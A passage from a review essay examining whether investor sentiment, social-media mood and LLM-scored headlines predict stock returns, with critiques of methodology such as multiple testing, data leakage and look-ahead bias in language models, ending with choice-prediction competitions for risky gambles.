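where each sum covers the five previous trading days, the return is that of the Dow Jones index, and the controls include recent volatility and the day of the week. The coefficients cₖ measure what pessimism adds once the model includes recent returns and trading volume.

A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism preceded a next-day return 8.1 basis points lower (a basis point is 0.01%), a difference larger than the Dow's average daily gain. Returns over the following four trading days made up 6.8 basis points of that difference, and the remaining 1.3 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

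Prices should have stayed down if the column had contained new bad information. Their fall and recovery instead fit the noise-trader model of De Long and colleagues.

| What the column's pessimism reflects | Next day | Rest of the week | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bad information | Prices fall | Prices stay down | No clear prediction |
| Information already in prices | No effect | No effect | No effect |
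| Pessimistic mood | Prices fall | Prices recover | Higher when mood is extreme in either direction |

The volume results also fitted the last row. Trading was heavier on days after unusually high or unusually low pessimism.

To test whether the column contained late news that traders took a few hours to absorb, Tetlock measured returns only from 10 a.m. on the following day, by which time traders could have read both the newswire and the printed paper. The effect shrank by no more than a quarter, and most or all of it still reversed. But Tetlock acknowledges that prices would follow the same path if many investors briefly became less willing to bear risk or needed cash, so the reversal does not prove that they made a mistake.

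A 1% fall in the Dow also raised the next column's pessimism by about 6% of a standard deviation. An index that merely moves with the market will therefore appear to predict returns unless the model accounts for past returns, as Tetlock's does. The evidence that pessimism predicted returns was weak for 1984 to 1991 and much clearer for the 1990s.

Tetlock then tested a simple strategy based on the column, buying the Dow for one day when negative words were in the bottom third of the previous year's range and shorting it for one day when they were in the top third. The strategy made an average of 4.4 basis points a day, or 7.3% a year, and had positive returns in 12 of 15 years. But it required trading on about two days in three, so any cost above 4.4 basis points per trade would have eliminated the profit. Commissions on Dow futures were below one basis point, but the gap between buying and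 selling prices, the effect of a large order on the price, and taxes could easily have pushed the total above 4.4. Tetlock does not claim that the strategy would have been profitable in practice.

In *Sentiment during recessions*, García (2012) counted positive and negative words in two *New York Times* financial columns from 1905 to 2005. A one-standard-deviation change in tone moved the next day's Dow return by 12 basis points in recessions but only 3.5 in expansions. More than half of the initial move reversed within four days. To explain the larger effect in recessions, García cites psychological evidence that anxious people are more receptive to advice, even bad advice. He also found a strong effect on Mondays from columns written over the weekend, when there was little business news but more people read the paper.

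The recession result is hard to use for forecasting because American recessions were officially dated only in retrospect for almost the whole period. An investor in 1930 could have noticed that times were hard, but could not have looked up whether the stronger effect applied. García also accepts that a rational explanation could fit some of the evidence, since traders might react to news differently when the state of the economy is uncertain.

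Lachana and Schröder found a similar pattern in more recent text. The tone of daily market articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment website, was related to short-term returns on the American market, and its effect on prices was temporary.

### The Twitter-mood dispute

The best-known claim about social media and share prices comes from *Twitter Mood Predicts the Stock Market*, which Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng released in 2010 and published in a journal the next year. It attracted wide press coverage and had more than 2,500 citations on Google Scholar by April 2017. Their program scored tweets from 2008 on six moods, such as calm and happy, using a word list expanded from a psychological questionnaire. Calm appeared to forecast the Dow two to six days ahead. A neural network that used the calm scores correctly predicted the direction of the index on 13 of 15 trading days in December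 2008 (86.7%). Random guessing would do that well about 0.4% of the time.

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, give several reasons to doubt Bollen and colleagues' result, including the number of tests. Bollen and colleagues tested the six moods and a standard positive–negative score, each with one to seven days of past readings, and counted any p-value below 10% as significant. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if mood had no effect.) That makes 49 tests, of which about five should pass by luck alone. Seven passed, five of them for calm. Those five were not separate confirmations, because the model with four days of readings includes all the readings in the model with three.

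The choice of data is another weakness. Bollen and colleagues had tweets from 2007 and early 2008 but left them out without explanation. For at least some of the analysis, they also standardised each day's mood score with an average that included later days, which is a form of look-ahead bias. The accuracy figure covers 15 days that they chose because the market had calmed down. If that accuracy held generally, a trader who followed the predictions would have an annual Sharpe ratio above eight. Campbell and Thompson's monthly figure for American shares since 1871 is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 0.4.

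Lachanski and Pav then tried to reproduce the result. They bought tweets from Twitter containing the same phrases, such as "I feel" and "I'm". They also extended the sample back to July 2007, which gave them 10.7 million tweets. They did not have the original scoring program, so they built a list of calm and anxious words and scored the tweets in two ways.

Lachanski and Pav's results were more mixed than their conclusion. In the original period, from February to November 2008, the simple word-count score did forecast the Dow, with p-values between 0.029 and 0.084 at the five lag lengths they tried. When they added the seven earlier months, the p-values rose to between 0.126 and 0.294. The other score was significant at the 10% level at only one lag length in the original period and at none in the longer one. They also reported the lowest p-value among several ways of handling weekends, which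 should have made an effect easier to find.

The original program may have measured calm better than Lachanski and Pav's word list, and they say that Bollen and colleagues never gave a meaningful reply to requests for help. But a relationship that depends on leaving out seven available months is a poor basis for a forecast, and the months it covers included some of the largest daily moves in the Dow's history. The delay is also suspicious, because the pessimism Tetlock measured affected prices the next day, whereas calm supposedly took at least two days.

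Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, raised tens of millions of dollars to trade on the idea and closed within a year. The firm then offered its mood indicators to day traders, and its assets sold for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about the forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with 87% accuracy.

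### Forecasting the whole market

Baker and Wurgler's result concerns differences in returns between shares. It is harder to forecast the equity premium, the return on the whole share market minus the return on safe assets. The baseline is again the historical average.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Investor sentiment aligned*, reported that investor sentiment could predict stock market returns. They argued that the usual measures of sentiment share noise unrelated to future returns, and they built a new index that removed it. The index forecast the market both in the data used to estimate the relationship and out of sample, and it did better than well-known economic predictors.

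In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov retested this index and other published predictors with data up to 2020. In-sample, the index remained one of the best. Its t-statistic, which measures an estimate relative to its uncertainty, was 2.66, and the estimated effect had the same sign in both halves of the data. But its out-of-sample R² was −1.24%, so an investor would have made more accurate forecasts with the historical average. In the earlier example, where the historical average has a mean squared error of 25, the sentiment forecast would have an error of about 25.3.

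Of the 32 predictors in the same group of tests, only sentiment and one other had an in-sample t-statistic above 2, and both predicted less accurately than the historical average out of sample. The share of equity in new issues, one of the six components of the Baker–Wurgler index, did no better as a separate annual predictor. In one version of the test, its estimated effect was −8.10 in the first half of the data and −0.15 in the second.

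Like sentiment, many other proposed predictors of the equity premium have failed. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample.

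The longer data do not support the claim that the index forecasts the market better than a simple average. A negative R² does not prove that sentiment is useless, though, because a genuine predictor can do badly for long periods, as Campbell and Thompson showed. The stable sign in both halves is also evidence in the index's favour.

### The Reddit index and share prices

Wagner and Metzler tested whether their Reddit index forecasts prices from one day to the next. They compared posts on r/wallstreetbets with the S&P 500 index of large American companies, posts about 41 companies linked to artificial intelligence with an index of those companies' shares, and posts on r/Bitcoin with the price of Bitcoin. The model is close to Tetlock's:

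z(t) = a + Σ bₖ z(t−k) + Σ cₖ Reddit(t−k) + Σ dₖ VIX(t−k) + day of the week + error

Each sum again covers five trading days. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing. The variable z(t) is the number of standard deviations between the price level and its average over the previous 365 days. Tetlock forecast the daily return instead, which makes his coefficients easier to interpret.

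In a stricter version, Wagner and Metzler first predicted each day's Reddit reading from that day's price, the previous five days' prices and the previous five readings. They then replaced the index with the difference between the actual and predicted readings, which should reflect mood that neither prices nor earlier mood explains.

| Effect of yesterday's Reddit reading | S&P 500 | AI shares | Bitcoin |
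|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 0.0204 (p < 0.001) | 0.0122 (p = 0.105) | 0.0117 (p = 0.012) |
| After removing prices and past sentiment | 0.0117 (p = 0.020) | 0.0120 (p = 0.102) | 0.0109 (p = 0.023) |
| Trading days | 2,307 | 746 | 2,307 |

A one-unit rise in the Reddit index is associated with an S&P 500 price level 0.0204 standard deviations higher the next day. If the S&P 500 has averaged 6,000 over the past year with a standard deviation of 300 points, that is about 6 points, or 0.1%. The Reddit index has a standard deviation of 1.2, so a typical change in mood goes with a move of about 12 basis points, similar in size to the effects that Tetlock and García found in newspapers. The coefficient is 43% smaller in the stricter version, so a good part of the original relationship came from prices or from mood that had persisted for days.

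The AI result is not statistically significant, but the stricter estimates for AI shares and the S&P 500 are almost identical (0.0120 and 0.0117). The AI sample starts in January 2023 and has a third as many days, so it may be too small to detect an effect. The result does not show that Reddit mood matters less for AI shares than for the S&P 500, or that it matters for AI shares at all.

The model explains about 97% of the variation in the S&P 500's level, but this figure is nearly irrelevant. Today's price level is almost always close to yesterday's, so a model without sentiment would score almost as well. A useful measure would be how much sentiment improves forecasts of the daily change, as measured by the out-of-sample R². Wagner and Metzler fitted their price model to the whole period and did not test it on later data or simulate a trading strategy. Their results therefore show only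 how well the model forecasts in-sample, not whether it could make a profit.

The later coefficients allow a rough reversal test. For the S&P 500, the effects of readings from two to five days earlier are −0.0086, −0.0093, 0.0163 and −0.0093. Together with the first day's 0.0204, they sum to a little over 0.009. Since the price level carries over almost completely from day to day, this suggests that about half of the initial gain disappears within a week, as expected if part of it came from mood. The changes in sign look erratic, though, so this is weak evidence.

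The result held when Wagner and Metzler left out 2021, the year of the GameStop episode, but weakened when they judged each day's mood against the previous 730 days instead of 365. The first-day coefficient fell from 0.0204 to 0.0069 and was no longer significant. Nothing in the theory makes one year the right comparison, so this sensitivity is a real weakness. In the most recent period, from 2023 to April 2026, the first-day coefficient was larger, at 0.0310, but the five coefficients were not jointly significant. Wagner and Metzler plausibly attribute this to the shorter sample.

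They also looked for signs that posts lead to trades. When they replaced the price in the model with the total trading volume of the S&P 500, none of the Reddit coefficients was significant, in contrast to Tetlock's finding for newspapers. This is not a strong test, since private investors accounted for only about 17% of American share trading in early 2026, and a change in their activity might not show up in the total. Still, the proposed mechanism, in which Reddit users become optimistic and then buy, lacks direct support.

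The index predicted prices more strongly when the market was falling. Wagner and Metzler identified every fall of at least 5% from a peak and estimated the effect separately for the days between peak and trough. The first-day coefficient was 0.0375 on those days, 3.4 times the 0.0109 at other times. García's newspaper effect was also 3.4 times as large in recessions as in expansions (12 basis points against 3.5), although the close match is surely a coincidence.

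Investors cannot trade on this difference, because the labels depend on later prices. On the day itself, an investor does not know whether a 2% fall will grow to 5%, or whether yesterday was the trough. A joint test of all five days' coefficients was also not significant, so the evidence for a stronger effect in falling markets comes only from the first day.

Wagner and Metzler's model also leaves out how much attention investors are paying to the market. *The Social Signal* (2023) measured attention and sentiment separately, using posts about individual companies on Twitter, Stocktwits and Seeking Alpha. It found that positive sentiment preceded higher returns the next day, while heavy attention preceded lower ones. The Reddit index subtracts negative posting from positive, so a general surge in posting largely cancels out and the index carries little information about attention. *The Social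 Signal* also found that attention was similar across the platforms but sentiment was not, so a result from Reddit may not carry over to another site.

### Headlines scored by language models

Large language models have made it easy to apply the same idea to individual companies. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang gave ChatGPT headlines about companies and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. They used headlines published after the model's training data ended, so the data could not have included what the shares did next. They then compared the scores with later returns by simulating an investor who bought shares in companies with good scores and sold short those with bad ones.

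The scores captured most of the market's immediate reaction, which an investor reading the headline would usually be too late to trade on. They also forecast some further movement in the same direction. Unlike the reversal Tetlock found, this continued movement suggests that the headlines contained real information that investors were slow to take in. A successful forecast from the tone of text is therefore not necessarily evidence of irrational mood, and in this case investors more likely erred by reacting too little.

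The further movement was strongest for small companies and after bad news, and in both cases trading on the forecast is expensive. Small companies' shares have wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and profiting from bad news means borrowing shares to sell. A strategy that replaces its holdings every day incurs these costs each time, so its return before costs is a poor guide to what an investor would keep.

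Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the strategy's returns declined as more people used language models. We would expect this if the profit came from reading headlines faster or better than other investors, because prices move sooner once many traders have the same tool. But market conditions also changed over the same years, so the timing alone does not establish the cause. Still, the early returns are a poor guide to what the same method would earn now.

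## Do forecasting models with behavioural inputs beat models without them?

Most machine-learning forecasts of share prices combine sentiment with past prices, trading volume and other market data, so a good result does not show how much the behavioural input contributed. Testing the same model with and without that input, on data from after the training period, can isolate its contribution. Few published studies do this cleanly, and those that come closest report mixed results.

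### Adding sentiment to a price model

Akusta (2025), in *Integrating market sentiments for stock price prediction*, forecast Nvidia's share price using data from January 2023 to March 2024. FinBERT and TextBlob, a general-purpose program, each scored the sentiment of 9,400 news headlines about the company. Akusta then gave the scores to two kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron passes a fixed list of numbers through several layers of calculation. A bidirectional long short-term memory network (Bi-LSTM) processes a window of past days as a sequence, both forwards and backwards.

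The baseline for each network used only daily closing prices. Other versions added FinBERT's scores, TextBlob's scores or both. Akusta also divided the 15 months into three phases and trained separate models on each. These are the Bi-LSTM's root mean squared errors on the test data, in dollars:

| Period | Prices only | With FinBERT | With TextBlob | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 months | 60.2 | 46.5 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
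| Rising phase | 13.4 | 23.0 | 14.6 | 27.8 |
| Flat phase | 14.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Steeply rising phase | 43.1 | 85.9 | 112.3 | 111.6 |

Adding TextBlob's scores cut the error by 38% over the whole period. But in both rising phases, every version with sentiment did worse than the one using only prices, and in the steep rise FinBERT's scores doubled the error. Akusta concludes that sentiment helps most when the price has no strong trend. The evidence is thin, because the test set is 20% of each phase, which is only about 20 days for a phase lasting a few months.

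With the perceptron, the order of the two programs was reversed: its error over the whole period was 36.7 with FinBERT and 60.4 with TextBlob. If one program measured mood better, it should probably have helped both networks more, so the reversal looks like noise from training on so few days. The best perceptron had an error of 30.7, but it also received the previous three days' prices, so its improvement cannot be credited to sentiment.

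The baseline is also weak, because Akusta does not include a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's, which is hard to beat. Nvidia's shares rose from about $140 to about $900 over the period and typically moved by 2% or 3% a day, so that forecast would have missed by less than $20 on average. The best Bi-LSTM missed by about $30.

### Building opposing investors into a network

Luo, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Behavior*, put the psychology into the design of the network. Their model, B4, starts from the idea that optimistic and pessimistic investors interpret the same news differently. It uses BERT to turn each day's news into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, and it converts a window of share prices into vectors of the same kind. It also places two markers, UP and DOWN, in front of the news. After the network has processed everything,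 each marker has its own vector. Luo and colleagues treat the UP vector as the bullish interpretation and the DOWN vector as the bearish one, and define bias as the difference in how much weight the two give to each part of the input:

bias = (h_UP · hᵀ − h_DOWN · hᵀ) / √d

Here h is the processed input, h_UP and h_DOWN are the two marker vectors, and d is the length of each vector. Training pulls the UP vector towards a summary of the market on days before a price rise, and the DOWN vector towards it on days before a fall. Training also groups nearby days on which the price moved in the same direction, to represent momentum.

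The data cover 110 of the largest companies on the American stock market, including some foreign ones, from 2018 to 2021. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on the first 70% of the period and tested it on the rest. Their main results compare B4 with seven other models on ten companies, one from each industry. Three of the seven combine text and prices, and Luo and colleagues class the other four as contrastive language models, which learn by comparing examples. B4 had the highest total return for nine of the ten companies. For the tenth, the broker Charles Schwab, a standard transformer network returned 111% and B4 returned 70%.

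The seven baselines do not include buying and holding the shares. American shares rose strongly in 2021, so part of B4's return may have come from owning them at all. Some of the comparisons also seem to cover different periods. For Netflix, B4's total return of 32.3% and annual return of 37.8% imply a test of about ten months. StockNet, one of the older models, had a slightly lower total return of 31.9% but a higher annual return of 49.0%, which implies a test of about eight months.

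Luo and colleagues ran an ablation in which removing the component that contains the UP and DOWN markers reduced the return for nine of the ten companies. Apple's return fell from 30.1% to −1.5%, while Schwab's, the exception, rose from 69.7% to 89.1%. This is the most direct evidence that a behavioural component helps any of these models, but the results need checking. For all ten companies, the returns listed for another ablation, which removed the conversion of prices into vectors, are identical to those of DUALformer, one of the seven competing models.

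Even a sound ablation would not show that the component represents investors' biases, because the markers are trained on the next day's price direction, not on data about what investors believed. Markers with neutral names such as A and B might have worked just as well, and comparing them with the original markers would have been a useful control.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

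Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Overreaction as an indicator for momentum in algorithmic trading*, tried to forecast large moves in Apple's shares over intervals of 1 to 15 minutes. A move counts as an upward overreaction if

return(t+1) > θ × σ(t) + 2c

where σ is recent volatility, θ sets how extreme the move must be, and c is the cost of one trade, which they put at 0.1%. If σ is 0.1% and θ is 4, the return must exceed 0.6%. The definition does not consider whether the news justified the move, so a reasonable jump after good earnings also counts as an overreaction.

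A language model scored tweets about Apple for fear, joy and other emotions. Lis and colleagues trained four types of model on these scores, along with recent returns, volume, volatility and the number of tweets. The data run from January 2019 to June 2022, with the last 20%, about eight months, held out for testing. The baselines were buying and holding, random trading, and a simple rule that trades in the direction of a large move. The table compares the annual Sharpe ratios of the best model and the best simple rule.

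| Interval | Best machine-learning model | Simple rule | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.90 | −1.01 | 0.021 |
| 5 minutes | 0.69 | −0.94 | 0.045 |
| 10 minutes | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.601 |
| 15 minutes | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.883 |

The best model at one minute made only two trades, so its Sharpe ratio means very little. The test is also short, and the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio, roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, is about 1.2 here. By that estimate, even the 1.9-point gap at one minute is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.7, though Lis and colleagues' own test gives a stronger result.

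The simple rule uses neither tweets nor machine learning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Lis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the emotion scores. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and found that volatility mattered most at every interval, while emotions contributed little at one minute and more at longer intervals. But SHAP measures only how strongly a model responds to an input, so a model that responded strongly to fear in the wrong way would have a high SHAP value for fear and make worse forecasts.

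*Deep Learning for Short-Term Equity Trend Forecasting* (Luan, 2025) used 40 indicators calculated from prices and volume, which Luan describes as signs of panic selling, herding and rebounds. A multilayer perceptron ranked shares by their expected return over the next five days. The average daily correlation between its ranking and the actual one was 0.034, compared with 0.014 for another type of neural network and 0.011 for a simple linear model. All three models received the same indicators, so the study compares algorithms and doesn't show whether behavioural inputs improve forecasts.

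The psychological labels are also doubtful, since herding is hard to identify from prices and volume alone. One indicator that Luan lists under momentum and herding is highest for the shares that have fallen most over five days. A neural network can learn to reverse the sign, so this need not harm the forecast, but it weakens the claim that the model has captured herding.

### How a useless input can look useful

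A random split between training and test data can produce an illusory gain. Suppose a share costs 100 on Monday and 104 on Wednesday, and both days are in the training data. A model can estimate Tuesday's price at 102 without any skill, but a real forecaster on Monday does not know Wednesday's price. Akusta reports shuffling the days before setting aside 20% of them for testing. Yet the Bi-LSTM's average miss was $1.60 on the training data and $30 on the test data. A shuffled split would usually produce a much smaller gap, so the program may not have split the data as described.

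Data from the test period can also leak in through scaling. Researchers often rescale prices so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a share rises from 150 to 900 and the scale uses the whole period, a price of 300 becomes 0.2, so the model's input already reflects the later high of 900. Lis and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating their scales from the training data only.

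Luan's test data also influenced training. He trained the model on data from before 2023, stopped when its error on later data no longer improved, and then tested it on those same later data. He also reports a return of more than 800% over five years, but his paper dates from September 2025, so those five years must include some that the model trained on.

The choice of shares can introduce hindsight too. A researcher who picks Nvidia in 2024 already knows that it has done very well, and a result from one company may depend on that company's history. Using 110 companies is better, but if the researcher picks the largest companies at the end of the period, the sample will favour those whose shares rose.

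Outsiders find it harder to detect that a researcher tried many variants, because the failures may never be published. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless variants at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.25% for each variant would reduce this chance to about 5%. Variants of the same model usually give similar results, so the true chance at the 5% level is lower than 64%, but it remains well above 5% unless the variants are almost identical.

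The same problem affects Sharpe ratios. Over one year, the best of 20 independent strategies with no skill will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. Over eight months it will be about 2.2, which is higher than any in the Apple study. Lis and colleagues list eight values of θ, seven probability thresholds for trading and at least five rules for how long to hold a position, which makes at least 280 possible versions of each model at each interval. They chose the probability threshold on the training data, which is legitimate. But they seem to have picked the best model at each interval using the same results they then tested for significance.

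Trading costs can make a strategy lose money even when its forecasts have predictive value. A strategy that gains 0.04% a day before costs earns about 10.6% over a year of 252 trading days. If it makes a round trip every day at a cost of 0.05%, it loses 0.01% a day, or about 2.5% a year. Holding each position for two days would earn 0.08% per trade, or 0.03% after costs, but only if the forecast still worked on the second day.

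Luan says that his results do not fully include trading costs, which matter a great deal for a strategy that reselects its shares daily. Lis and colleagues deduct 0.2% for each round trip. One of their networks made 888 trades at the 15-minute interval. If each was a full round trip, costs would have come to about 178% of the money invested, and the network would have needed very large gains before costs to earn its small reported profit. Either the count includes partial trades or the calculation needs checking.

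### When a language model has already read the outcome

A time-ordered split does not keep future information out of a test that uses a large language model. Even if the researcher supplies only a headline from 2020, the model was probably trained on later articles about what happened next. The same problem could affect the Reddit index, because GPT-5.1 labelled posts going back to 2015.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for look-ahead bias by asking models to predict things that nobody could have known from the text supplied. A model that predicts them correctly must have used later information. They found evidence of the bias when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

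Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall directly. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, a company's name and a date, and asked whether the company's shares had risen or fallen that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The prompt contained no news, so any confident answer had to come from training. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

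Gao and colleagues define lookahead propensity (LAP) as the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". They then ask whether the model's headline forecasts are better where LAP is high:

return(t+1) = a + β₁ forecast + β₂ LAP + β₃ (LAP × forecast) + error

A positive β₃ means that the model's forecasts track outcomes more closely when the text is more likely to have been in its training data (a higher LAP), which suggests that memory contributes to the forecasts. Stocks whose headlines the model rated one step better, such as good instead of neutral, returned 0.21 percentage points more the next day. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP increased this difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. When the model forecast companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the same rise in LAP strengthened the link between forecasts and outcomes by about 12%.

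LAP fell almost to zero after December 2023, when the model's training data end, which is strong evidence that LAP measures memory. β₃ also became insignificant in 2024, but this is weaker evidence because LAP was close to zero everywhere, which left little variation from which to estimate β₃. The sample was also much smaller, with 7,568 headlines after the cutoff compared with 91,357 before it, according to the slides for the study, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*.

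To measure how much look-ahead bias inflates results, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, each on text ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. They scored about 61,000 headlines twice, once with a model whose training text ended the year before the headline and once with the 2024 model. The first set of scores produced a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 and the second 3.65, so most of the apparent forecasting power remained without look-ahead bias.

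Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. It comes from a regression of returns on the clean score and on the difference between the two scores:

return = β₁ × clean + β₂ × (contaminated − clean) + error

The premium of 26.4 basis points is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the difference, not the amount that contamination added to the forecast. A similar change in the score itself had an effect of 28.3 basis points for the clean models and 33.0 for the contaminated one, a gap of 4.7. β₂ can also be positive without look-ahead bias. If two models read the same headline and make different random mistakes, the second score adds useful information even when neither model has seen future data. Comparing two clean models would show how much of the premium arises this way.

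### Why contamination does not always help

In an earlier experiment, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) replaced company names and product names such as Xbox in headlines with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 judged whether the news was good or bad in both the original and altered headlines. A simulated investor then bought the shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, holding each position for one day. The table gives the average daily return in basis points, before costs. GPT-3.5's training data end in September 2021.

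| Headlines | Period | Original | Names hidden | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, large companies | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

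Hiding the company names raised returns in the earlier period. It should have reduced them if memory of later prices had been the main influence. Glasserman and Lin attribute the rise to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the judgement of a headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan, perhaps because the deal later collapsed. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the headline as good news, and the shares initially rose 6%. The experiment measures only the net effect, so look-ahead bias may still have been present but smaller than the distraction effect.

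Training on later data can also make numerical models less accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, studied neural networks that forecast returns from past returns, with a separate version trained up to the end of each year. For American shares, the versions trained on later American data had larger errors than the version trained without it in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. An investor using their forecasts would also have earned less, by a median of 1.8 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk. Training on global data gave more mixed results.

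The arithmetic explains how extra information can hurt. Let e be the clean forecast's error, meaning the actual return minus the forecast, and let d be the change that the later training data make to the forecast. The reduction in mean squared error is

2 × average(e × d) − average(d²)

Suppose the clean forecast is 1% and the actual return is 2%, so e is 1. If the later version forecasts 4%, d is 3 and the reduction in squared error is 6 − 9 = −3. The forecast moved in the right direction but too far, so its squared error rose from 1 to 4.

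Chen and colleagues stress that a contaminated test is invalid even when the contamination lowers the score. Their clean versions may also benefit from some hindsight, because these networks did not exist at the dates of the earlier forecasts. One clean version's monthly American forecasts had 3.45% less squared error than the historical average. That reduction is more than three times the best monthly R² that Campbell and Thompson obtained from valuation ratios.

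### Remedies and their costs

Hiding company names is easy, but unusual details can still identify a company, and hiding the name may remove information that an investor at the time would legitimately have used. Telling the model to ignore later events is unreliable. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced past economic figures almost exactly despite such instructions, and masking did not prevent this.

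Testing only on events after the training cutoff removes the bias, but it leaves a short sample that must start over with each new model. Models trained only on earlier text allow a much longer test. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours of processor time to train each of theirs, and the models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Their results may therefore understate what a larger model trained the same way could do. Gao and colleagues' recall test detects contamination in existing models but does not remove it, and the researcher must be able to see the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.

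### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test compares two models that differ only in the behavioural input and receive the same amount of tuning. Since any extra input can change how a network trains, a third version should receive a placebo, such as another company's sentiment scores. The researcher should choose the companies by their size at the start of the period, calculate scaling factors only from past data, and retrain the models as time moves forward. If a language model produced the scores, its training text should end before the test period begins.

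For each day, the researcher can then calculate

D = (error without sentiment)² − (error with sentiment)²

and average D across companies. A positive average over many days favours sentiment, but the standard error has to allow for similar results on neighbouring days. Averaging across companies first matters because shares move together, so 110 companies on one day do not provide 110 independent tests. The significance threshold should reflect every variant tried, including those that failed.

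Both models also have to beat a simple forecast, such as the historical average for returns or today's price for tomorrow's price. If the aim is to make money, the gain must remain after trading costs when both models use the same trading rule. Luo and colleagues compared versions with and without a behavioural input, as did Akusta, while Lis and colleagues deducted trading costs. None of the four models has passed both tests.

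## Do psychological theories help machine learning predict people's risky choices?

Experiments with gambles test psychological theories more cleanly than share prices do. The experimenter sets the payoffs and probabilities, can ask a hundred people the same question, and can withhold new questions until the modellers have finished. Share prices are a poor test because nobody knows what investors believed or how much of a price change was due to news. A model that predicts choices between gambles may still be useless for predicting prices, but a theory that fails in these experiments has little to offer an investment model.

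### A competition with unseen gambles

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a Choice Prediction Competition that five of them organised in 2018. Teams trained their models on 210 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and then predicted people's choices in 60 more, which the organisers published only after the deadline for submitting models.

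The participants, mostly students in Israel, made 25 choices in each problem and received money for one choice picked at random. After each choice from the sixth on, they saw what both gambles had paid. Some gambles had up to ten outcomes, and in some problems participants were not told the probabilities for one gamble. The teams had to predict how often people would choose the second gamble in each block of five choices.

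The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations (ENO). This is the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. Let S² be the variance between people in how often they choose an option, and let d be the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for the whole population. A forecast based on the average of n people has an expected squared error of S² + S²/n, and the model has one of S² + d². The two are equal when

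n = ENO = S² / d²

The published scores imply an S² of about 0.11, so a model that misses the true average by seven percentage points has an ENO of about 22. The true average is estimated from about 120 people per test problem, so the calculation first subtracts the sampling noise, S²/120, from the model's measured squared error.

| Entry | Place | ENO | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
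| Machine learning with a psychological theory | 1st | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Best entry without machine learning | 2nd | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| Only entry without any psychological theory | 16th | 15.2 | 9.1 |

The ENO scores come from the 2019 version of the paper, and the last column shows them converted back into root mean squared errors. The winner did significantly better than the entry without theory, but its lead over the runner-up could easily be due to chance. Machine learning therefore added little to a good theory, while leaving out the theory made predictions noticeably worse.

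A single entry is weak evidence of what machine learning can do without theory, since its score depends on one team's skill. The organisers had also published two baseline models built on a psychological theory called BEAST, which encouraged teams to start from that theory. However, Plonsky and colleagues had looked for a good baseline that did not use a theory's predictions and had not found one, which supports their conclusion.

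In a parallel contest, teams had to predict the choices of 30 individuals. For each person, they could study 25 problems that the person had answered, and they had to predict the person's choices in five more, which other participants had also faced. According to the paper's April 2024 revision, none of the 12 entries beat the simple forecast that each person would choose as the average person did, so success at predicting average choices does not guarantee success at predicting individual ones.

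### How BEAST reaches a prediction

BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, explain that it treats people as relying on strategies that worked in situations resembling the present one. A person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

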